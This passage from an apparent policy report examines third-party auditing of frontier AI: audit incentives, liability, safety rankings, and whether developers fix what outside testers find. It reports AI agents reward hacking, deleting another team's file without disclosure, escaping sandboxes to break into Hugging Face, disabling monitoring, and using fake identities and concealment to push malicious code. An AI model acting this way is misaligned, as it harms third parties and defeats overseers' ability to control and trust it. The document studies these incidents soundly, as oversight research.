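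There may also be too few people to do the work. A full audit needs specialists in fields such as biology, computer security and corporate governance. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, illustrates how few experts there are and how often they change jobs. Since working on it, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Strict rules on conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further. Illinois doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether the free tokens that METR accepts would disqualify it.

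Illinois has given the industry until 2028, two years less than California's draft would have allowed. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training academic researchers and letting large accounting firms hire specialists as subcontractors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would address both the shortage and the payment problem. Accreditation also has commercial supporters. Desai (2026), whose firm sells accredited assessments, asks in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors.

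Auditors may also avoid the riskiest models if a developer could sue them over a critical report. Protecting them from such suits makes sense, but *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against leaving neither the auditor nor the developer liable for harm within the scope of the audit.

### How badly designed rules could protect companies

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) supports outside assessment but warns that a poorly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Such a system could overlook the main ways AI causes harm or neglect the harms that affect the most people. The centre's example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

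The danger is greatest when passing an audit earns legal protection. Suppose a flaw has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage and would cost $5 million to repair. A developer that would have to pay for the damage faces an expected loss of $20 million a year, so it makes the repair. Now suppose the law protects any developer that passes a $500,000 audit, and the audit doesn't examine this flaw. The developer can buy the audit and skip the repair, leaving the public with the expected loss. *Frontier AI Auditing* accordingly says that any liability shield should be very narrow.

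An official certificate can also make people more confident than the tests justify. In its companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the Center for Democracy and Technology notes that it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If a law lets developers advertise that they passed an audit, it should also require them to publish the audit's scope and level. A customer could then see, for example, that the auditors spent three weeks testing one chatbot and did not examine the developer's internal agents.

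### Whether duties would end voluntary openness

Legal duties could make developers less willing to volunteer information. California and Illinois require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and forbid materially false or misleading statements about whether they have done so. A developer that promises ten outside tests and completes eight may therefore break the law, even though it would have complied by promising two and completing both. This would give its lawyers good reason to recommend promising fewer tests.

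Both states protect good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, which reduces this risk, but developers still have an incentive to promise less. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access in October 2026, nine months after SB 53 took effect and three months after Illinois passed its audit requirement. This is weak evidence because it involves only one developer, which was also campaigning for regulation. The prospect of a duty can even encourage voluntary work. For example, Levi and colleagues, who advise companies, suggest a trial audit before 2028 to find problems early.

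The state laws may still change which testing developers volunteer for. The required audits concern catastrophic risk, so a developer with a limited budget might pay for them by dropping out of exercises like Singapore's, which looked for cultural stereotypes. A safe harbour would limit the damage, because outsiders could keep testing for problems the developer had stopped paying anyone to find.

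## Whether buyers, investors, insurers and courts reward outside testing

Outside testing is profitable for a developer only if customers, investors or insurers favor tested models over untested ones, and the gain exceeds what the developer loses through bad publicity, staff time and legal risk.

### Buyers

The best evidence would be purchasing rules that require outside test results, or surveys in which customers say those results changed their choice. Little of either is public, so market share has to serve as a rough guide. In November 2025 Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI for American companies. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports Menlo's estimate that Anthropic had 40 per cent of companies' spending on language models, up from 12 per cent in 2023. The survey points to the models' performance as a simple explanation,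 because Anthropic had 54 per cent of spending on coding, where customers soon find out whether a model does the job. The growth could also be a reward for testing, since Anthropic works with outside testers more than most developers do.

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 fits that explanation. Revenue rose 45 per cent from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion, which was disappointing because the company had been growing faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic struggled because customers disliked several of its models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Anthropic's Fable had problems with data retention. The first two reasons concern how well the models work, and the third concerns trust, but customers don't need outside testing to read a data-retention policy.

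The US government both tests AI models and buys them, but Anthropic's testing agreement did not protect its sales to the government. In February 2026, during a dispute with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology.

Buyers may still care about testing without saying so publicly. A bank's security team could ask for results in a private questionnaire, or a confidential contract could require them. Developers also behave as though somebody reads the results. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, lists nine outside organisations that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI. But regulators, researchers and reporters read the same launch documents as customers, so the number of testers is weak evidence of what customers want.

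### Gray Swan's public ranking

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares models on 17 safety benchmarks. One purpose is to help companies judge the risk of using a particular model, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks, tests new releases on them and keeps the test items private. Two of the benchmarks measure how often a jailbreak gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons, and each covers 54 models.

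The benchmark that drew the most attention measures reward hacking, or cheating by agents on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

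| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this ranking mean little. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent. One scenario could account for most of the difference between Fable and Astra. The large gaps are more convincing, because Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to reach 62.8 per cent.

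OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, and the coverage was good publicity for both. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, put their advantage in the headline. Gray Swan makes such coverage easy by offering press kits with charts, data and logos for each benchmark and model report, which a developer could also use in its own marketing. Google did worse, but its three models in the table range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so a customer learns much more from a model's score than from the developer's name.

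Gray Swan earns money from some of the developers it ranks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-sponsored its 2025 contest, and OpenAI used its Arena to test GPT-5. The tracker's changelog for 2 December mentions a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark. It also lists results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan apparently ranks one of its own products. The company publishes an independence policy, and the cheating scores show no obvious favouritism towards sponsors, since Google DeepMind has the worst score.

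Partner developers may also have a less obvious advantage on the jailbreak benchmarks. Gray Swan gets the attacks for its tests from the Arena's public competitions, and partners have received attack data from some of those competitions. A partner can train its next model to resist similar attacks and may then score better on the tracker, even if the model is no safer against other kinds of attack. This would be a commercial reward for taking part, but customers should not want to pay for a higher score without broader safety.

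### Investors

Anthropic's *S-1*, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public, appeared on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. Anthropic warns investors about models acting outside its control and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

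Anthropic evidently thinks that reputation affects sales. But companies list risks in a prospectus partly because investors can sue over omissions, so the length of the list is weak evidence of what investors value. The prospectus's tone may be better evidence. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic confirmed its plans for embedded evaluators but played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company selling shares would probably have emphasized that willingness if it expected investors to pay extra for expensive safety practices.

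Investors who want more outside testing will have little power to demand it. Anthropic will be a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, and Mowshowitz expects its founders to run it indefinitely through a special class of share. Analysts at PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance before the filing. The open questions that could change their score were the company's legal form, the founders' control and the status of the trust that helps govern it. These questions are about who makes the company's decisions, and a developer can answer them all well without letting any outsider test a model.

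One crude comparison suggests that investors ignore outside ratings. The nonprofit SaferAI grades how developers manage risk. In October 2024 it cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, or from "moderate" to "weak", after Anthropic replaced some numerical safety thresholds with less precise ones. A year later it cut the score again, to 1.7. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic's value then rose by more than $900 billion. But Anthropic's revenue was growing fast enough to hide any penalty for a lower safety score, and SaferAI was judging written policies, not testing models.

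Economists would usually try to isolate the penalty with an event study, which compares a company's share price just before and after an announcement and subtracts the whole market's movement. Event studies of software flaws or security certificates could give only indirect evidence about AI, where flaws are harder to repair completely. A direct study of Anthropic was impossible while its shares did not trade daily. Prediction markets offer a rough substitute. According to Mowshowitz, they implied that Anthropic's value fell by about 4 per cent after the third-quarter revenue figure. A similar fall after a bad outside evaluation, on a day with no other news, would show that investors pay attention to testing.

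### Insurers

An insurer has a clearer reason than an investor to care about testing, because it pays when something goes wrong. Suppose it covers a developer for $100 million and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a claim each year. It must charge at least $1 million a year. If an outside test convinced it that the chance was 0.5 per cent, it could charge $500,000 less, about enough to pay for a short audit.

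Turning test results into that percentage is hard. Most cheating does no insurable damage, but a single serious failure could cause enormous losses, so a model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of Gray Swan's runs does not have a 0.8 per cent chance of causing a claim. Car insurers can compare a driver's record with millions of past accidents, but insurers have no comparable history for the most capable AI models.

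Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that insurers also lack any trusted outside assessment of catastrophic AI risk. They support the FRONTIER Act, which would license independent organisations to check developers' safety frameworks, and expect insurance to follow once these organisations exist. Their forecast does not show that insurers already offer discounts for testing. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the entire insurance industry may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, testing could lower premiums for ordinary losses, such as when an agent deletes a customer's files, but the worst losses would remain uninsured.

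### Bad headlines and staff time

Reporters often cover outside tests when models fail them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. Two weeks later, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covered another British evaluation, in which agents took unauthorised actions online. *Scientific American* gave that article a second headline about agents going "rogue" with "a heap of deception".

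Five months later, headlines about Gray Swan's results praised OpenAI and Anthropic for how rarely their agents cheated. The models were newer, but the way the testers presented the results probably mattered too. A ranking gives the top developer something to advertise even if every model sometimes cheats, while a finding that all five models cheated does not. A developer that cares mainly about publicity should therefore prefer rankings it expects to win. But publicity value is a poor guide to which tests are useful, because governments and customers need to know about failures common to every model.

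Private testing avoids publicity but still takes time. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside evaluators up to three weeks of continuous access, including to early versions and versions without safety filters. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind allowed up to five weeks, paid its testers and set usage limits for each one. Its own experts then rated how harmful the answers were and wrote the reports. A finished model may bring in no revenue during these weeks, although a developer can reduce the delay by starting tests on an early version, as OpenAI did.

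Published exploits add to the staff time, since a developer may have to hurry a repair before criminals copy the attack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and identified Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a possible source of the test answers. They broke into the platform using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. The agents had accessed five customer datasets.

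Attorneys general soon demanded explanations. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and Pennsylvania's joined a coalition of 15 states (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued on 16 November. The state argues in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

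On 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had got past the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised parts of its own research systems and Hugging Face's. The state's more serious allegations, which remain unproven, are that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the preceding weeks, broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its monitoring and obstructed the investigation. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who objected that the state had singled the company out over a problem every major developer has found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

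The break-in shows that testing a model's ability to attack computers can cause real damage when the safeguards are off. OpenAI was running the evaluation in its own research environment, so the incident doesn't show that inviting outsiders is dangerous. But outside testers face the same danger, and involving another organisation adds one more place where the isolation can fail. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three companies months earlier. According to Freedman and Hadfield, a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet.

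### Test records in court

The California case also shows that a developer's own findings can be used as evidence against it. The state cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and research OpenAI published a month later on why more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the company should publish less.

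California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court accepts that the difference misled people, a developer that withholds a bad result also runs a legal risk.

The size of the fines would depend on how the court counted violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each person OpenAI had misled, and there were a million, the total would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and wants a court to order changes to its practices. Those changes might cost more than the fines or the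 lost profits.

A hypothetical example can show how a lawsuit of this kind changes the case for testing. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, and an unrepaired flaw has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs the developer $50 million in court. Without a test, the expected cost is 0.2 × 0.1 × $50 million, or $1 million. Now suppose a $500,000 test would certainly find the flaw if it exists. If a complete repair costs $2 million, testing and repairing costs $900,000 on average, so the developer should test. If the repair costs $4 million, the average rises to $1.3 million, and a developer that cares only about money would do better not to test.

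If courts punish developers for ignoring known flaws, the worst choice is to test and then leave the flaw unfixed. That would cost $3.5 million on average if the award tripled to $150 million. However, California also blames OpenAI for poor monitoring. If courts doubled the original award to $100 million for developers that failed to look, skipping the test would cost $2 million on average, and testing would cost less even with the more expensive repair. The suit could encourage or discourage testing, depending on whether the court penalizes developers for failing to look or only for ignoring flaws they knew about.

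A second lawsuit suggests that openness can attract legal attention. In November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with four examples of agents acting without human control, including an attempt to hack a university library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. All four involve OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and both companies had disclosed break-ins by their models that summer. But the nonprofits also sued the other three developers, so publishing less did not protect those companies from the lawsuit.

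### Developers that do little outside testing

The Future of Life Institute reviewed developers' reports of outside testing of their main models in 2025. It found no mention of outside tests for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4 but did not name the testers. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba may have arranged private tests, but customers would not have known about them and so could not have benefited from them.

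Seven experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* in July 2026, using evidence collected up to 3 June.

| Developer | Outside testing reported for a 2025 model | Risk assessment grade, 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Nine named organisations | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Organisations it did not name | C+ | C |
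| Meta | None mentioned | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | A Chinese government academy | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned | F | D− |
| xAI | Testers it did not name | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | None mentioned | F | F |

Mistral, a French developer that was not in the 2025 comparison, came last with an F. Developers that used more outside testers generally got better grades, but this is partly built into the institute's method, because three of the six measures behind the risk assessment grade are outside reviews of safety evaluations, outside testing before release, and bounties. A low grade therefore confirms that a developer did little outside testing, but isn't separate evidence that the developer suffered as a result.

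Commercial losses are harder to find. The institute calls Mistral the top European AI company and reports that both Mistral and xAI are seeking defence work. xAI obtained a testing agreement with the US government in May 2026, while Anthropic, which had the best overall grade, was fighting the Pentagon in court. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and has since helped to pay for Gray Swan's largest contest. Meta may have wanted a better reputation, the attack data, or both.

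Some developers can avoid the expense of testing because Gray Swan tests their models anyway. Its tracker covers models from Z.ai and Moonshot, for example. Declining to take part therefore doesn't keep a weak score private, and it may leave the developer with less of the attack data it would need to improve that score.

### Separating testing from quality

Skilled developers tend to build models that are more useful and harder to misuse. They also have more money to spend on outside testers. Test results and sales could therefore rise together even if no customer read the results. This may have happened with Anthropic's coding models.

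OpenAI's legal troubles followed a break-in, so here too nobody can tell how much of the damage came from the incident and how much from the findings OpenAI published afterwards. More outside scrutiny might have caught the weakness before July, or it might only have given California more documents to quote.

Gray Swan's launch offers a better chance to measure how buyers respond, because it gave them new information about models already on sale. If companies now cut their use of Gemini 3.8 Flash much faster than their use of similar models, and its price and abilities have not changed, the cheating score would be a likely reason. That would show only that buyers react to results, not that developers gain by volunteering. To test whether they do, an organiser with more volunteers than places could pick participants at random, then compare their sales with those of the developers it turned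 away.

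## Whether developers act on what outsiders find

Outside testing makes a model safer only if someone fixes the problems testers find. The best evidence on how often that happens comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published at Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. They looked for public signs that developers had responded to published findings about the most capable models, and found none for most of the serious findings.

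### What the Belfer Center counted

Casper and his colleagues gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers kept 211 adverse findings that were supported by evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as safety hazards under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

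Using the developers' frameworks as the standard was sensible, because a developer can't easily dismiss a finding about a danger it has promised to manage. But those frameworks mostly cover extreme risks, so the study would probably have excluded findings like the cultural stereotypes that testers recorded in Singapore. It therefore offers little evidence of how developers treat such findings.

A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly attributed it to the finding. The mitigation also had to be proportionate to the risk. A general promise to keep improving safety would fail this test, and so would a real repair that the company announced without mentioning the outsiders. By this standard, 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent, had no qualifying response.

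Governments responded to findings little more often than developers did. The Belfer Center study found some documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those 40 involved binding action.

### Why undocumented does not mean unfixed

This study counts a finding as answered only if the developer fixed the problem and publicly credited the finding. Suppose developers fixed 90 per cent of the serious problems reported to them but credited the findings in only about 16 per cent of those cases. The study would record responses to 14 per cent of findings. It would record the same share if developers had fixed only 20 per cent and given credit in 70 per cent of those cases. The figures therefore can't be used to determine whether developers fix most serious problems but rarely give public credit, or fix few and usually give it.

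A developer may have ordinary reasons to fix a flaw without crediting anyone. A round of training changes many behaviours at once, and the developer may not know which outside report a particular improvement addresses. A detailed description of a new safeguard can help people get around it. Crediting an outsider also creates a record that a plaintiff could use to show the company knew about the flaw. Public reporting is poor even where none of these reasons applies. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that model cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and cites analyses suggesting that the quality of reporting has declined.

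The sample contains only published findings, and developers have some control over what is published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes exit clauses that let a developer keep adverse findings private, so the public learns only that a review took place. Some flaws never appear in a published report because the developer fixes them before release. A finding published in August 2026 also had less than four months to draw a response before the study appeared.

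The study could also overstate how much developers fixed, since a company can document a mitigation that doesn't work. Casper and his colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. That still reflects badly on developers. A company that repaired a dangerous flaw after an outside report has good reason to tell customers and officials, and developers are usually willing to publicize their safety work. Their silence about 154 findings makes it hard to believe that they repaired nearly all of them, though the study can't show how many they did.

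The design of public red-teaming makes testers less likely to learn what developers did with their findings. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on interviews with 26 people and observation of three public events. It describes most exercises as four steps: organisers assemble a group, give it access, invite it to provoke bad behaviour, and then analyse the evidence to reduce that behaviour and test future models. The public takes part in the third step. Nothing in the fourth obliges anyone to tell the testers what changed, and a participant who spent 50 minutes at a laptop has no power to demand it. The report also found an imbalance of power, because these events let the public judge systems that companies have already built but give it no say over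 systems in development.

### What a developer can repair

A developer can rarely remove a flaw completely, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and no small group of them causes the flaw by itself. The developer of a closed model has five main options for dealing with a flaw.

| Repair | What the developer changes | What it can cure | What it leaves |
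|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Software that checks requests, answers or actions | Harmful requests and actions of a kind the filter recognises | The model's own tendency, and anything the filter misses |
| Instruction | Text that the model receives before the user's message | Misunderstandings about what is allowed | Cases where the model disregards the text; products that use other instructions |
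| Further training | The model's parameters | The tendency itself, if the lesson carries over to new situations | Situations unlike those in training; older versions still in use |
| Restricted access | Who may use the model, or some of its abilities | Misuse by people who lose access | Misuse by people who keep it, and harm the model does unprompted |
| Revised documentation | The model card | Customers' mistaken expectations | The behaviour |

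Developers often make an easier fix first and leave the more thorough one for later. When tests around the release of Claude Mythos 5 showed weaknesses in some areas of child safety, Anthropic addressed most of them by changing the instructions in its Claude app and said it was working on training fixes for future releases. The changed instructions protect people who use the app, but they don't automatically protect the customers of a downstream developer who accesses the model directly and writes different instructions.

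Training can fix problems more broadly, but it can also cause them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company saw signs that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was learning to cheat for rewards. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks responsible and resumed from an earlier copy. It later tested the cause by training a model on 80 real tasks that could be won by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems, behaving worse than it had before this training. Finding and removing such tasks should therefore help somewhat, though Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour.

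Changing the model card is the weakest of these repairs, but it can be the right one when the model works as designed and the developer promised too much in the card, as in some of the reports on the open model OLMo. None of the five repairs lets a developer fix copies of an open-weight model that other people already have.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

One recent finding drew an unusually full public response. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking exercise in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions,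 in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

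AISI noticed only because its security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute accepted part of the blame. It had no system for monitoring the exercise live, it had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the task led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

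These conditions make it hard to say what needed repair. A customer using a filtered model would not have had the same set-up, and a sealed test environment would have protected the maintainer whatever the agent did. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Better containment would have prevented the harm but left the tendency to deceive, so a full response had to address both.

### How Anthropic answered

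Anthropic first responded on 31 August, in the same post that described its training problems. It had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and built a filter that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards to follow new rules. Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should confirm that each task is solvable, state in the instructions what is off limits, and watch the run live.

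All of this responds specifically to the finding, and Anthropic named AISI's incident as one of the reasons for it. It would probably count as a documented response under the Belfer Center definition. But most of it changes the conditions around the model, and the post describes no retraining of Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks and held some back until staff could review them, which may improve later models. The company's month-long overhaul of its training tasks began in April, before AISI's test, so the test can't have prompted it.

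On 23 October Anthropic published a fuller reply, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which confirmed the nine runs and examined what they show about how reliably the model acts as intended. UK AISI released its own investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the same day. According to the AISI report, the two analyses were independent, although the researchers discussed their findings along the way. A few people at each organisation could read the complete transcripts. AISI is sharing them with METR so that an evaluator with no part in the incident can review both accounts.

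Anthropic had separately promised METR access to records of other break-ins by its models, and preparing for that review led the company to improve its own search before METR had reported anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and disclosed three incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling material for METR, the company came across transcripts the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

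### Why the model attacked a real person

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives AISI's account of the causes. During the original exercise, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, the researchers recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation with no internet connection.

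On long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Once there were about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when left to continue the task with all 16 statements, it attacked in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

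That experiment usefully measured the effect of an instruction, which cut the attack rate from 100 to 12 per cent. This is a large improvement but far from a complete fix. With only 25 runs, the true rate with the instruction could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction from the user or the operator might also have worked better than one in a summary.

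They also examined the model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited the fact that the maintainer's project contained a guidance file for Anthropic's coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect it arose because training rewarded the model for finishing tasks. Their evidence for this is indirect because they lacked details of the training.

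Motivated reasoning also weakens filters. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the after-the-fact monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because it would have accepted Mythos 5's explanation that its actions were legitimate.

### Whether the newer models are better or warier

AISI then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, running each exercise several times. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent (1 run in 300), and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also did so, in 32 per cent of runs, although it usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

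The newer Claude models' better results may mean that Anthropic repaired the flaw, or only that the models recognised the test and behaved well for that reason. In only 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended), while the newer models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

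Anthropic's own figures give another reason for caution. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of the company's simulations, down from roughly 80 per cent for an earlier Mythos model. AISI's rate also fell, to 0.3 per cent, and a reader who saw only that figure would think the problem nearly solved. The two sets of simulations evidently posed different problems, so neither figure is a general failure rate.

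Semafor reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing before release. AISI tested Mythos 5.1 later, but by then any remaining flaw was already in a released model. AISI had found the problem, so it was the obvious organisation to check the fix before release, and leaving it out weakened an otherwise good response.

Researchers could make progress on the disagreement by looking only at runs in which the newer models show no sign of suspecting a test. If the models still don't attack, training deserves more of the credit. This wouldn't settle the matter, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Records of ordinary use would be better evidence, because the model has less reason to suspect a test there.

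### A record that would show a repair

Showing that an outside finding led to a repair requires a record that connects the finding to a particular change and that change to different behaviour. The record of the Mythos 5 case contains more of this evidence than most.

| Entry | Why it matters | In the Mythos 5 case |
|---|---|---|
| The finding, with its date, the model version and the test settings | Others need to know what to test again | Public since 4 August |
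| How often the model failed before the change | Without it, nobody can measure an improvement | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs; attacks in 60 per cent of later simulations |
| The change, its date and the finding that prompted it | Separates a response from work already under way | Clear for the filter and the rules for testers |
| A retest by the people who found the flaw, including new scenarios | The developer may have trained the model on the old ones | Done after release; test awareness clouds the result |
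| Versions and users the repair doesn't reach | An older model may still have the flaw | Some partners still had Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards at the end of August |

The retest must also include enough runs to show whether a fix worked. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21 per cent of its July runs. If a developer changed nothing and ran the exercise five more times, it would have a 31 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. With 20 runs, that chance falls below 1 per cent. Detecting rarer failures takes far more runs. Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, which suggests a failure rate below about 1 per cent in AISI's scenarios, but that estimate is optimistic because the runs repeated the same 100 exercises.

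Filters need a different kind of check, because a statement that a filter exists doesn't show how often it misses. An outsider has to attack the filter itself, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring systems earlier in the year.

Some of this record could help attackers, so not all of it can be public. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full findings to the company and to a body that oversees evaluators, which would hold the company accountable for any corrective action. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limits. To track repairs, that statement would also need a later entry recording whether the developer made the change and whether it worked. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy,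 transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying repairs and following up. Without such procedures, no one is responsible for asking why a developer has not responded to a finding.

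## An open model tested in public: OLMo at DEF CON 2024

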